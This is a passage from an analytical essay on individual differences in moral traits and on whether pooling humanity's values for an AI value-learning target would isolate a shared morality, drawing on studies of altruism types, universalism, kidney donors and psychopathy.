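*V* is the variance between people, *E* is the error variance of one answer, and *n* is the number of answers. Suppose the group mean is 0.3, *V* is 0.04, *E* is 0.36, and Maria's answers average 0.9. After one answer, the estimate for her is 0.36, because a single extreme answer is more likely to be a fluke than a sign of an extreme person. The estimate rises to 0.60 after nine answers and 0.84 after 81.

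To test the model, Kim and colleagues estimated people's weights from their first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models. Two gave everyone the same weights, and the third estimated each person's weights separately, without a group average. The hierarchical model predicted better than all three, and its predictions improved as the team increased the sample from four people to 128, since each new person improved the estimate of the group average. In a separate analysis of 1,727 Americans, people took longer over dilemmas where the model put the probability of swerving near 50 per cent, as one would expect if they were weighing the two outcomes against each other.

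None of this shows that moral weights follow a bell curve. Kim and colleagues assumed the curve and did not compare it with other shapes. Their results do show that people differ in their weights and that knowing the group helps to predict the individual. Pulling estimates towards the average also makes unusual people look more ordinary than they are, which is a drawback for studying the extremes.

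Later models let individuals differ in more ways. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) modelled 23 trained annotators who had labelled 35,108 tweets by the moral foundations expressed in them. The annotators often disagreed. The researchers trained three versions of a language model to predict how a particular annotator would label a tweet the model had not seen, and scored each version from 0 to 100, penalising both missed and wrong labels.

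The first version of the model treated all annotators alike and scored 62.6. The second added each annotator's leaning towards or against each label, much like a high or low threshold, and scored 66.8. The third also gave each annotator their own weights for the features the model extracted from the text, and scored 72.8. So the annotators seem to have differed in what they responded to in a tweet as well as in how readily they called it moral. The gains were largest for authority and purity. However, 23 annotators are too few to show the shape of a distribution, and people can recognise a moral concern in a tweet without sharing it.

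### Three types of altruist

Economists estimate the altruism weight from choices about real money. In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) asked 174 students in Zurich to choose repeatedly between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner. Some choices left the student ahead of the partner and others behind, and the cost of changing the partner's payoff varied. Each student made 117 such choices, then made them again three months later. The team excluded 14 students whose choices were very inconsistent.

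They described a student's preferences by the formula

(1 − *w*) × own payoff + *w* × the other person's payoff

Dividing it by 1 − *w* gives own payoff plus *a* times the other person's payoff, with

*a* = *w* / (1 − *w*)

The altruism weight *a* is also the most, in francs, that a person will pay to give someone else one franc. A student with a *w* of 0.2 has an *a* of 0.25 and will pay up to 25 centimes.

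Whether altruism follows a bell curve depends partly on which of these formulas researchers choose, even when they measure altruism in money. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for *w* are evenly spaced, but the corresponding values of *a* are 0.25, 1 and 4, so *a* does not follow a bell curve if *w* does.

Bruhin and colleagues fitted a mixture model, in which the population consists of a few types and everyone of the same type has the same weights. They set the number of types, and a computer then found each type's weights and population share that best explained the participants' choices. The table shows the results of the first session, converted to the altruism weight *a*.

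| Type | Share of students | *a* when ahead | *a* when behind |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strongly altruistic | 40.5% | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Moderately altruistic | 47.4% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Behindness averse | 12.1% | −0.13 | −0.30 |

A negative weight means the student would pay to make the partner poorer. Behindness-averse students would pay about 30 centimes to take a franc from a partner who had more than they did. (Bruhin and colleagues report 78 centimes, but their formula implies 30.) When these students were ahead, their weight was not reliably different from zero.

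Bruhin and colleagues found no purely selfish type, although several earlier experiments had classified about half of their participants as selfish. They think those experiments were too coarse to detect people who give only when it costs them little. Paying $10 to give someone $40 takes a weight above 0.25 on the other person's payoff. A moderately altruistic student who is ahead would refuse, but would give the $40 if it cost only $2. An experiment that offered only the $10 choice would classify this student as selfish.

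The model assigns each student to a type based on how well each type explains the student's choices and how common each type is. Suppose that strong altruists make up 40 per cent of students and moderate altruists 50 per cent, and that a student's choices are 20 times as likely from a strong altruist as from a moderate one. Ignoring the third type, the probability that the student is a strong altruist is (0.4 × 20) / (0.4 × 20 + 0.5 × 1), or 94 per cent. Nearly all the actual probabilities were close to 0 or 100 per cent. Three months later, 76 per cent of students fell into the same type, though only nine of the 19 behindness-averse students did.

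These clean assignments are weaker evidence for separate types than they seem. Over 117 choices per student, small differences in the probability of each choice multiply into very large ones, so the model assigns a student to a type with near certainty even when the student is only slightly closer to that type than to another. It would do much the same if altruism varied continuously. A better reason for choosing three types is that their weights stayed about the same between sessions, while the weights in models with two or four types did not.

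The types also predicted behaviour in new games. In one, the partner could trust the student with money, and the student could repay that trust at a cost. Personality, background and cognitive ability explained 5.9 per cent of the variance in students' choices, and adding the three types raised this to 34.9 per cent. Replacing the types with a separate estimate for each student gave 34.3 per cent.

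This near-tie could mean that people come in three kinds and that the remaining differences hardly matter, but it could also reflect noise in the individual estimates. The team estimated each student's weights separately, without the pull towards the group average that a hierarchical model provides, so the estimates were quite noisy. A fairer test would have compared the three types with a hierarchical model that had a continuous distribution of weights. Differences within the types did carry some information, since using both sets of estimates raised the figure to 37.4 per cent.

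The types themselves changed when the same laboratory studied a broader population. Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, gave 1,731 Swiss adults 12 sets of seven possible divisions. They grouped people with similar choices, without assuming any formula or fixing the number of groups beforehand. Three large groups emerged in each of four sets of data:

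- Inequality-averse people (45 to 53 per cent) would pay to help someone poorer than themselves and also to take money from someone richer.
- Altruistic people (30 to 42 per cent) would pay to help someone poorer but not to take from someone richer.
- Predominantly selfish people (10 to 24 per cent) mostly took as much as they could.

This experiment gives more direct evidence for clumps, because many people's most frequent choice was exactly the equal division or the one that paid them most. But every set of options included an equal division, while the Zurich students could never choose one. Students may also care less about equality than other people. The differences in options and samples could therefore explain why the two experiments produced different types.

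As in Zurich, sorting people into three types predicted new choices about as well as estimating each person separately. The three types predicted between 66.5 and 72.5 per cent of choices exactly, compared with 67.9 to 70.4 per cent for the individual estimates. A standard machine-learning method with no formula for how people weigh their own payoff against someone else's predicted only 28 to 33 per cent.

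### Several traits at once

People differ in many moral traits, and describing a population requires knowing how those traits correlate as well as how each one is distributed. If ten traits were independent, only about one person in 1,000 would be in the middle half of the population on all ten. If the traits were perfectly correlated, half of all people would be, even though the ten separate curves could be identical in both cases.

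Even altruism takes at least two numbers to describe, one for how much people care about others and one for how widely they spread that care. Jon might give strangers a weight of 0.1 and his family and friends a weight of 0.9, while Maria might give everybody a weight of 0.5. Averaged across the two groups, they would be equally altruistic.

*Moral Universalism* (Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann, 2019) measured how widely people spread their care. About 6,600 Americans were asked to divide an imaginary $100 between a random stranger and a member of one of their own groups, such as a neighbour or someone of the same religion. Participants could not keep any of the money, so their general generosity did not affect the result. They made 16 of these decisions, then repeated the comparisons by dividing 100 "trust points" to show whom they trusted more. The more evenly people divide the money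 and the points, the more universalist they are.

Lasting differences between people accounted for over 30 per cent of the variation in their answers, while differences between the groups they were comparing accounted for less than 10 per cent. So someone who favours their neighbours tends to favour people of their own religion too. Universalists gave less to local causes and more to national and global ones. They also had fewer friends and reported being lonelier. The same universalist might seem mean to members of a local church and generous to staff at an international charity.

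Universalism may reflect an opinion more than the strength of a feeling. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden surveyed 64,000 people in 60 countries for *Universalism* (2025) and found that universalists tended to hold more left-wing views, although the pattern varied considerably between cultures. In an earlier version, *Moral Universalism* (2022), they attributed the variation almost entirely to people's moral views about how to treat different kinds of relationship. For example, if Jon believes that a good father puts his children first, stronger sympathy might only make him give them more.

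In the American survey, universalism in altruism and universalism in trust had a correlation of 0.56. If both follow bell curves, about one person in 44 is more than two standard deviations above average on a given trait. About one in 200 would be that high on both, compared with about one in 1,900 if the traits were independent. Working out how common a combination of traits is, or whether it exists at all, therefore requires knowing the correlations.

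Egoism, spitefulness and psychopathy tend to occur together, and some psychologists think that many such "dark" traits have a common core. The dark factor of personality is a score for this core, a general tendency to pursue one's own benefit while disregarding or causing harm to others. ScienceAlert describes a 2021 study of more than 1,200 adults in which this score was more stable over four years than any single dark trait.

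The score also varies with the society people live in. According to the University of Copenhagen's *“Dark” personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality*, Ingo Zettler and four colleagues analysed data from 1.8 million people in 183 countries. Dark traits were more common where corruption, inequality, poverty and violence had been worse.

A common factor need not come from a single mechanism. Life in a corrupt society could make people both more suspicious and more willing to cheat, so these traits would correlate even if separate parts of the mind produced them. The dark factor is also not simply the altruism weight reversed, since a person with a weight of zero is indifferent to others, while a spiteful person will give something up to hurt them.

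### Different strengths or different procedures

Two people can also give different answers because they consider different things. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) studies universalisation, which means judging an act by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it.

In their main example, 20 holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a powerful new hook becomes available. If a few people use it, they catch more fish and nobody is worse off. If many do, the fish die out. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will, so he would do no harm by using it. Someone who judges by actual consequences should approve, however many others would *like* to use it. Someone who universalises should approve if few others would like to use it and object if many would.

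John's action was acceptable to 76 per cent of participants when none of the others was interested, but to only 44 per cent when all of them were interested and had held back to protect the fish. The team then asked 350 people to judge the case six times, with the number of interested people ranging from zero to 19. Fifty-five per cent approved every time, 18 per cent disapproved every time, and the remaining 27 per cent changed their answers. As a group, those who changed their answers became much less approving once enough people were interested to destroy the fishery. When the team changed that threshold, the point at which this group's approval dropped shifted accordingly.

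The average does not show this pattern. If all of the 27 per cent approved below the danger point and disapproved above it, overall approval would fall from 82 to 55 per cent, even though the number had not changed the answers of nearly three-quarters of participants.

Steady answers do not prove that someone used a different procedure. In Levine and colleagues' model, the probability that a person who universalises will accept an act is

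1 / (1 + e^(*τ* × *D* + *β*))

where *D* is how much worse things would be if all the interested people acted than if nobody did. *τ* is the person's sensitivity to that difference, and *β* is their general strictness. Someone with a *τ* near zero and a very low *β* would approve every time, and so would someone who had never thought of universalising. Factual beliefs may also play a part. When the team asked other participants about the consequences, 14.6 per cent thought that even one person using the hook would make things worse, which could explain many of the steady refusals.

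A study could distinguish these explanations by making the imagined harm more severe. If Jon is only weakly sensitive to what would happen if everyone used the hook, he should object once the harm is severe enough, such as a famine instead of a poor fishing season. If he never considers that question, the severity should make no difference. Levine and colleagues did not test this, and they left open whether universalising is a lasting trait or something a person does only on some occasions.

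"Same machinery, different strength" is a good description when people respond to the same things in the same direction, and when those who respond weakly still act if the stakes are high enough or the cost is low enough. It fits the strong and moderate altruists in Zurich well. Both groups gave their partners positive weight, with more weight when ahead than when behind, and the moderate altruists helped when it cost them little. Even the behindness-averse students repaid trust about as often as the moderate altruists when the cost was low, though by their estimated weights they should never have done so.

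It fits less well between the altruistic and the inequality-averse groups in the larger Swiss sample. An altruist would not pay to take money from someone richer, however much their concern for others increased. Inequality-averse people may use the same formula as altruists, with a weight on others' payoffs that turns negative when they have less than the other person, or they may just follow the rule "make it equal" without weighing payoffs. Only people who weigh payoffs will give up on equality when it becomes expensive enough.

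## Does pooling everyone's values isolate what they share?

People differ so much in their moral weights, and perhaps in their procedures, that a description of humanity as a whole might seem to describe no actual person. Yudkowsky nevertheless expected in 2001 that superposing everyone's dispositions would reveal a common morality.

### Clouds, lasers and a candy bar

Yudkowsky pictured a preference as a cloud in the space of possible events, with events that satisfy it strongly near the centre and those that satisfy it weakly further out. Superposing a preference means laying everyone's clouds on top of one another. If they have nearly the same centre, the result is one slightly larger cloud. Selfish preferences have different centres because each is about a different person, so together they form a thin haze that favours nobody in particular. Altruistic preferences add up, especially those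 that treat everyone alike. Yudkowsky compared the difference to that between a laser, whose light waves are in step, and an ordinary beam.

He then asked whether this was fair, and answered with the example of two children arguing over a candy bar. The boy wants all of it, and the girl wants each of them to have half. A compromise between their proposals would give him three-quarters because he asked for more. Yudkowsky thought compromise could settle some disputes, but not what fairness requires. If 95 per cent of humanity thinks an equal split is fair, and each of the rest thinks it would be fairer to get the whole Solar System, he thought the majority should decide.

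This method differs from the laser, whose waves add up. Adding up proposals and averaging them gives the boy three-quarters. Suppose 100 people are dividing a cake. Ninety-five want equal shares, and each of the other five wants the whole cake. The average of their proposals gives each greedy person 1.95 per cent of the cake and everyone else 0.95 per cent each. With 8 billion people and the same proportions, each greedy person would still get about twice as much as each of the others. The greedy claims would cancel out only if everybody were equally greedy. If the 100 people voted instead, equal shares would get 95 votes and no greedy proposal would get more than one.

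The 95 per cent figure was a supposition. It may well hold for a candy bar that neither child has earned, but in the experiment Smith and Kurzban described, people who had done more of the work preferred to divide the earnings in proportion to work done. Yudkowsky's guess that at least 95 per cent of people would object to an AI exterminating humanity to solve a mathematical problem was safer. He thought people need not agree on everything, as long as what anyone could lose over the remaining disagreements was tiny compared with what everyone gained.

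### Averaging removes noise but keeps shared bias

A simple model shows what averaging can and cannot do. Suppose that each person's disposition on some moral question is a number with three parts:

disposition of person *i* = *g* + *b* + *d*ᵢ

Here *g* is a good part that everyone shares, *b* is a bias that everyone shares, and *d*ᵢ is the person's own deviation. The deviations are as often positive as negative, and average zero in the long run. The average over *N* people is then

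average = *g* + *b* + average deviation

If the deviations are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, their average over *N* people has a standard deviation of 1/√*N*, which is 0.01 for 10,000 people. A shared bias of 0.3 stays at 0.3, which is 30 times as large as that noise. Asking a million people would reduce the noise to 0.001 but would not change the bias.

We also can't determine *g* and *b* separately from the data, because only their sum is observable. An average of 1.3 could be a good part of 1.0 plus a bias of 0.3, or a good part of 1.3 with no bias. We need a standard other than people's shared feelings to identify part of those feelings as a bias.

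*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to researchers who had trained a language model on crowd-sourced moral judgements, illustrates this point with a contest to guess the weight of an ox. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the mean of the guesses made at a fair was very close to the true weight. The high and low guesses had largely cancelled out. If a thick winter coat had made everyone guess 50 pounds too high, the mean would also have been 50 pounds too high. Weighing the ox would have exposed that mistake, but there is no comparable way to check moral judgements. The paper gives the example of prejudice against Roma, a bias that most people share in some parts of Europe and that a model trained on their judgements could learn.

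The deviations also have to be independent, which is unlikely among people who share schools, newspapers and scriptures. A correlation of only 0.01 between any two people's deviations would be too weak to notice between acquaintances, but it would raise the noise in an average of 10,000 people to about 0.1, the same as in an average of 99 independent people.

Besides pooling people's values, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to examine its own values for circular reasoning and for influences that should not have shaped them. This might catch a prejudice that rests on a factual mistake. But the AI would learn its standards of criticism from people too, so a bias that also affected those standards could survive both the pooling and the examination.

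### Which dispositions cancel?

Averaging everyone's values does not necessarily cancel people's favouritism towards their own groups, because the average tilts towards groups that are larger or more partial. Suppose there are two groups and each person favours their own by one unit. The average tilt towards the larger group is its share of the population minus the other group's share. It is zero if the groups are equal in size, 0.2 if they divide 60 to 40, and 0.8 if they divide 90 to 10. If the groups are the same size but members of one favour it by two units and members of the other by one, the average tilts by 0.5 towards the more partial group.

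Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied this problem in a 2018 proposal to fit a formula to each person's answers about self-driving cars and then average the formulas' weights. They assumed a majority and a minority, each made up of people with identical preferences, and asked how often the averaged formula would give the minority's preferred choice when the two groups disagreed. Even when everyone answered honestly, the minority got its choice less often than would be proportional to its share of the population, and the shortfall was larger when the groups' views were further apart.

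With two moral considerations, such as the number of survivors and their ages, a group's weights can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. The averaged weights are then an arrow between the two groups' arrows, nearer to the majority's. Suppose that the groups' arrows are equally long, that dilemmas of every kind are equally common, and that the minority is 30 per cent of the population. The minority wins just under 30 per cent of disputes if the arrows are 30 degrees apart, 26 per cent at 90 degrees, 13 per cent at 150 degrees, and none if the groups want exact opposites. People may also exaggerate their views to pull the average their way. Feffer and colleagues found that the average may then never settle, and that if it does, the majority wins every dispute.

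Whether partiality cancels out can depend on how we describe it. If parental love is a set of wishes about particular children, those wishes differ in every family, and pooling them leaves equal concern for all children. But many parents also accept the rule "put your own children first", which is the same in every family, so pooling reinforces it just as it reinforces altruism. Curry and colleagues found praise for helping relatives in 47 societies. Superposition could therefore produce either strict impartiality or universal family loyalty, and someone has to choose the description before pooling begins. Yudkowsky gave special weight to altruism that people state as an objective principle, but people can state family loyalty that way too.

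Revenge is similar. Maria may resent one neighbour and Jon another, but both may accept the rule that wrongdoers should suffer. If that rule is as widespread as the ethnographies suggest, a pooled humanity would believe in retribution. Someone who thinks that criminals deserve to suffer would count this belief as part of *g*, and someone who thinks that punishment is justified only by its effects would count it as part of *b*.

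Indifference to animals survives pooling under either description. People who disregard the suffering of farmed chickens are all biased in the same direction, and the chickens contribute nothing to the average. Future people are also missing from the pool, so if everyone alive would like to use up something their descendants will need, no descendant's values offset that preference. In the two-group calculation, this is the case where one group makes up 100 per cent of the pool and none of its partiality cancels. Milder condemnation of distant wrongs, where it exists, should cancel more fully, since people in distant places are also in the pool.

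### Defining human values as the evolved part

An alternative to averaging people's values is to keep only the ones they share and leave the rest unspecified. Several writers have looked to biology for these shared values. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) proposed describing human values partly through emotions and behaviour common to all mammals. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) divided human values into mammalian values, human thought, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution.

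*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (Dearnaley, 2025), a LessWrong post from December 2025, goes further by defining human values as the evolved adaptations that affect which outcomes people prefer. Dearnaley proposes this definition as a target for AI systems that try to learn what people value. It covers only what people are disposed to value and why, and deliberately leaves aside whether they are right. Dearnaley admits that much of evolutionary psychology still consists of plausible stories that are hard to test, so although the definition specifies what researchers should look for, most of that research remains to be done.

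On this definition, human values are only a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and not others. Suppose that everyone's altruism weight lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Everyone would then give up $2 to give a stranger $40, so the shared part ranks giving above keeping. People would disagree about giving up $10 for the same benefit, so the shared part doesn't rank those options. Dearnaley thinks the shared part clearly rules out killing all humans but mostly leaves open how to balance individual rights against group cohesion.

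Some disagreements might follow a shared rule. If people who grew up in dangerous times consistently gave more weight to social cohesion, Dearnaley would count that conditional strategy as a human value.

Staying silent where people disagree prevents a majority from overriding a minority, but someone still has to decide how much agreement makes a value shared. The behindness-averse students in Zurich would not have given even $2 to a partner who was ahead of them. If one spiteful person can veto a ranking, almost no shared rankings remain, but if 95 per cent agreement is enough, the majority can override the minority again. When asked about this in the comments, Dearnaley had not decided what should happen if 2 to 4 per cent of people turned out to carry different genes for the shared values.

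One commenter objected that on questions people cannot settle individually, such as a country's immigration law, politics suggests a division closer to 50–50. The commenter thought that a definition of human values should at least enable someone to make a decision. This is a serious objection to using the shared part as a complete guide to policy, but a much less serious one to using it to rule out disasters such as human extinction, which hardly anyone favours.

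The same commenter also argued that evolved morality is tribal and that concern for all humanity is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley agreed that this was true of our ancestors, but replied that it makes sense to treat the whole species as the tribe in a connected world with nuclear weapons. Dearnaley added that the instinct to think of a tribe as a small group has become harmful. The commenter answered that technologically advanced tribes are destroying each other now.

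Dearnaley's reply gives everyone a reason to avoid a war that could kill everyone, but not a reason to count everyone equally. A powerful alliance could avoid such a war and still exploit outsiders. The post derives equal concern from the sense of fairness that evolved among members of a group. Extending the group to 8 billion people is a further step, and the shared adaptations may well discourage it.

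Dearnaley also keeps a limited role for idealisation, asking what idealised people would want when an evolved preference does serious harm in modern conditions. For example, people love sugar and fat because these were scarce on the savannah, and many now eat so much of them that they become ill. A reader pointed out that this approach continues Yudkowsky's later proposal more than it replaces it, and Dearnaley largely agreed.

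### Who belongs in the pool?

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of Yudkowsky's proposal, includes only humans who exist now. The AI would act only where most of them, once idealised, would want the same thing. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023) argues that the pool should include every being that can have experiences such as suffering, which would cover farmed and wild animals and any digital minds that may exist in future. Designers cannot leave this choice to the AI, because it cannot start until someone has specified whose wishes to idealise.

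Most people would reject a plan to idealise only the wishes of men, or only those of the designers' own chief executive. The idealised men might care about women as much as about themselves, but they might not, and women would then have no protection. Moret argues that animals would depend on idealised humans in the same way and would be at greater risk, because people tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them. Factory farming is further evidence of this risk. If men had kept women in such conditions for slightly better food, we would have more reason to worry about what idealised men would want.

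Moret thinks the stakes are enormous because a civilisation with very advanced AI could spread wild animals to other planets or run simulations full of suffering minds. Others have replied that if animals ought to count, idealised humans would realise it. This reply is not enough by itself, because one could use the same reasoning to justify leaving out women. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that human preferences already include some concern for animals, and that it would be hard to defend building a machine that cares about animals more than people do.

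Including animals would create a new problem of unequal groups. Chickens outnumber people, so if each chicken counted as much as each person, people would be a minority of those whose values shape the AI. Giving chickens less weight would require choosing a number, and pooling can't determine what it should be. It is also unclear what idealising a chicken's wishes would mean, since a chicken wants food and space but presumably has no view about fairness. Moret says that other considerations could outweigh the reasons for including animals, and is not certain that including them would be the best choice in practice.

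The evolutionary definition leads to a different conclusion about who counts morally. Dearnaley counts pets, to some extent, as members of human society, but gives no moral weight to minds that people have built instead of bred. In a follow-up, *Constitutional AI Alignment* (2026), Dearnaley treats moral standing as a strategic choice with consequences for society, and considers it irrelevant to that choice whether a being has inner experiences. Moret's only reason for including any being is its capacity to suffer.

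### From "everyone has it" to "it is good"

Even a perfect method of pooling would only identify dispositions that people have. As David Hume pointed out, a description of what people are like doesn't entail that they ought to be that way unless we add a premise that connects the two.

Agreement could be strong evidence of moral truth if people had formed their views independently, as the visitors to Galton's fair mostly did with their guesses. But if people agree because they inherited the same disposition from the same ancestors, the agreement of 8 billion people is closer to one independent judgment than to 8 billion.

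Some philosophers doubt that our evolved values are a reliable guide to what is right. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, ask us to imagine learning that someone gave us a pill designed to make us believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but we would no longer be justified in holding it. Evolutionary debunking arguments liken natural selection to this pill, because it favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

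Debunking arguments can be selective. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued that evolution undermines egoism but not universal benevolence, and other philosophers have made similar arguments against retribution and against favouring our own species. If these arguments succeed, they can sort the shared part into *g* and *b*, which averaging cannot do. But universal benevolence escapes debunking because selection is unlikely to have produced it. That also makes it unlikely to be among the evolved adaptations that everyone shares, so the value that best survives debunking may be one that only some people hold.

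Debunking needs an extra premise too. Guzmán (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Evolutionary Debunking*, argues that we can't infer whether a moral belief is justified from its causal history without a further philosophical claim connecting the two. The pill story works because we already know the pill had nothing to do with botany. Whether natural selection had anything to do with moral truth depends on what moral truth is, and metaethical views differ on that.

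The moral realists whom debunkers usually attack hold that moral facts do not depend on anyone's attitudes. They could argue from a disposition's being universal to its being good if they added that shared human dispositions track those facts at least roughly. They would then have to explain why selection for reproduction should have produced dispositions that track moral facts.

Sharon Street, one of the best-known debunkers, prefers constructivism, the view that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's attitudes. A constructivist does not need our attitudes to track anything, and accepts that creatures with a different evolutionary history would have had different moral facts. To support pooling, constructivism needs the further premise that the procedure should start from what everyone shares. If it starts from each person's own attitudes, the values peculiar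 to Jon have as much authority over him as the values he shares with Maria, and pooling has no special role.

One can also defend using the shared part without claiming that it is good. Dearnaley takes an engineer's view, in which a tool should do what its users want. Yudkowsky's concern in 2001 that nobody's peculiar values should rule everyone else suggests a premise about fairness, that a powerful system should act on what nearly everyone shares because this favours no faction. Realists and constructivists could both accept that premise. Acting on it would protect people somewhat from one another, but it would not protect animals or future people from a bias that everyone alive today shares.

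## What are people at the extremes of moral traits like?

The nearest evidence on much stronger or weaker moral traits comes from people already near the extremes. At the altruistic end, psychologists have mostly studied people who gave a kidney to a stranger. Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, began studying these donors in 2010, after research on psychopathy, a personality disorder marked mainly by callousness and antisocial behaviour. She says in WBHM's *Giving a kidney to a stranger?* that she thought of psychopathy as a spectrum and wondered who might be at the other end.

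### Kidney donors' brains and choices

Marsh's team first scanned the brains of 19 donors and 20 other adults while they looked at photographs of faces. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic* (2014) describes the donors as more sensitive to distress. According to Discover's *Seat of Selflessness Found in Brains of Extreme Altruists*, the donors' amygdala, a part of the brain that processes emotions, responded more to fearful faces, and their right amygdala was 8 per cent larger. *Psychopathy to Altruism*, a review, notes that the amygdala is smaller in some people with psychopathy, which fits Marsh's idea. But in a group of 19, a few unusual brains can shift the average a lot.

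Later experiments compared brain activity when people felt pain themselves and when they watched a stranger in pain. *Extraordinary Altruists Exhibit Enhanced Self–Other Overlap in Neural Responses to Distress* reports that the two overlapped more in 25 donors than in 27 controls. *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress*, a finer analysis, reports that donors responded more strongly than controls to a stranger's pain, but that this difference was no longer detectable after the researchers prompted everyone to empathise. The controls could apparently respond in much the same way but did so less readily. However, some difference in the response to fear of coming pain remained after the prompt.

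Donors also differ in social discounting, the tendency to give up less for people who are less close. Participants imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, from their best friend or nearest relative at number 1 to a virtual stranger at number 100. They then choose repeatedly between keeping a larger sum and keeping $75 while someone on the list also gets $75. A simple formula describes most people's choices:

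amount given up = *V* / (1 + *k* × *N*)

*N* is the other person's place on the list, *V* is the amount before any discount for distance, and *k* is how steeply generosity falls with distance. Suppose *V* is $75. Someone with a *k* of 0.05 will give up $37.50 for the 20th person and $12.50 for the 100th. With a *k* of 0.01, they will give up $37.50 even for the 100th, which is an altruism weight of 0.5, like Maria's. Georgetown University reported that the kidney donors Marsh's team studied gave up as much for the 100th person as controls did for the 20th. The donors did not see the 100th person as any closer to them than the controls did.

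### How extreme is an extraordinary altruist?

Donors and controls differed in social discounting by about 0.8 standard deviations. *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality* (Amormino, Kagel and colleagues, 2024) used this figure to plan a later experiment. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, about one control in five is more generous to distant people than the typical donor.

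In 2017, 258 people in the United States gave a kidney to a stranger, fewer than one in a million. If they had been the most altruistic millionth of the population, they would have been at least 4.75 standard deviations above average. Measurement error makes the gap in altruism scores between donors and controls look smaller than it is, but even if half the variance in the scores were error, the true gap would be only about 1.1 standard deviations. People who volunteer as controls may also be kinder than average, which would hide part of the difference. Even so, the typical donor seems to be only moderately unusual in altruism, given how rare donation is.

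*Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* (Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, 2023) compared 207 controls with 347 people from six groups: 132 who had given a kidney to a stranger, 68 who had given one to a particular person, 12 liver donors, 55 donors of bone marrow or blood stem cells, 53 humanitarian aid workers, and 27 winners of a medal for risking their lives to save others.

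Honesty-humility, an unwillingness to exploit others for one's own gain, set these people apart most consistently. Five of the six groups scored higher on it than the controls, and the sixth, the liver donors, had only 12 people, too few for a reliable comparison. Four groups discounted less for social distance. For people who had given a kidney to a stranger, the estimated discount rate, *k*, was about a quarter of the controls', though the data were compatible with anything from a tenth to two-thirds. Four groups also had less personal distress, a tendency to become upset oneself when someone else is in trouble.

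Given one altruist and one control, a model using the most informative measures would identify the altruist about 76 per cent of the time. An extra point of honesty-humility raised the odds of being an altruist by 84 per cent. But if the chance of donating a kidney to a stranger is one in a million, an 84 per cent increase still leaves it below two in a million. So almost no one with a typical donor's traits donates. Good health, time off work and hearing that such donations are possible probably matter a lot.

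Rhoads and colleagues tested people only after they had acted, so the act could have changed them. The researchers think this is unlikely, partly because people who had come to see themselves as compassionate would probably report unusual empathy, and the altruists did not. Hospitals also screen kidney donors for health, and a calm temperament may help a candidate get through the screening. This screening might explain the donors' low distress, but not that of the medal winners, who did not go through it.

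### Are their other moral traits raised too?

Rhoads and colleagues asked two samples of Americans what extraordinary altruists are like. Both samples expected them to score higher than average on honesty-humility and to be more outgoing, agreeable, conscientious and open to experience. The altruists did score higher on honesty-humility and were less selfish than other people, but they did not score higher on the other four traits.

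Their moral values show a similar pattern. Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, compared 61 kidney donors with 58 controls. Donors scored higher on care, by 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 5, which is about half the usual gap between American liberals and conservatives. They also scored higher on impartial beneficence, 4.60 against 3.98 on a seven-point scale. One question on that scale asks whether people should feel obliged to give away a kidney, but the difference remained when the researchers left it out. Donors did not differ reliably on fairness, loyalty, authority, purity or willingness to harm some people to help more. Nor did they give higher priority to benevolence or universalism in Schwartz's sense. (One person recruited as a control later gave a kidney to a stranger, so the team counted them as a donor.)

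A larger study confirmed only part of this. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 176 controls with 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger and 119 effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with what they give. Both altruistic groups again scored higher on impartial beneficence, and they extended moral concern to a wider range of beings. But neither scored higher on care, and both scored lower on fairness and loyalty. The fairness questions cover both equal shares and rewards for contribution, so the altruists may have rejected only the idea that people must earn help. The loyalty result also depends on the questionnaire, since organ donors scored higher than controls on loyalty to their group in one based on Curry's theory of cooperation.

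Impartial beneficence is therefore the best-supported difference in moral values between donors and other people. Evidence is mixed on whether donors care more about harm in general, and nobody has shown that they are fairer or more loyal overall.

### Is psychopathy a matter of degree?

At the other end of the range, psychologists have asked whether people with psychopathy form a separate class or are simply very callous. *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis* describes the usual test, taxometric analysis, which the psychologist Paul Meehl and colleagues developed to tell a distinct class from a continuous trait. One version measures the correlation between two signs of psychopathy, such as lack of guilt and indifference to others' feelings, at different levels of a third sign. If there are two classes, the correlation should be strongest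 at levels where members of both are mixed, because there each sign reveals the most about which class a person belongs to. If the trait is continuous, the correlation should be about the same at every level.

Using the standard checklist for psychopathy, a Canadian team led by Grant Harris found early evidence of a distinct class of psychopaths among mentally disordered offenders. But *The 'antisocial' person* notes that the class appeared in the items about antisocial behaviour and not in those about callousness and lack of remorse. Other researchers later questioned the method. Larger studies of prisoners in the following decade, using the same checklist, found differences of degree instead.

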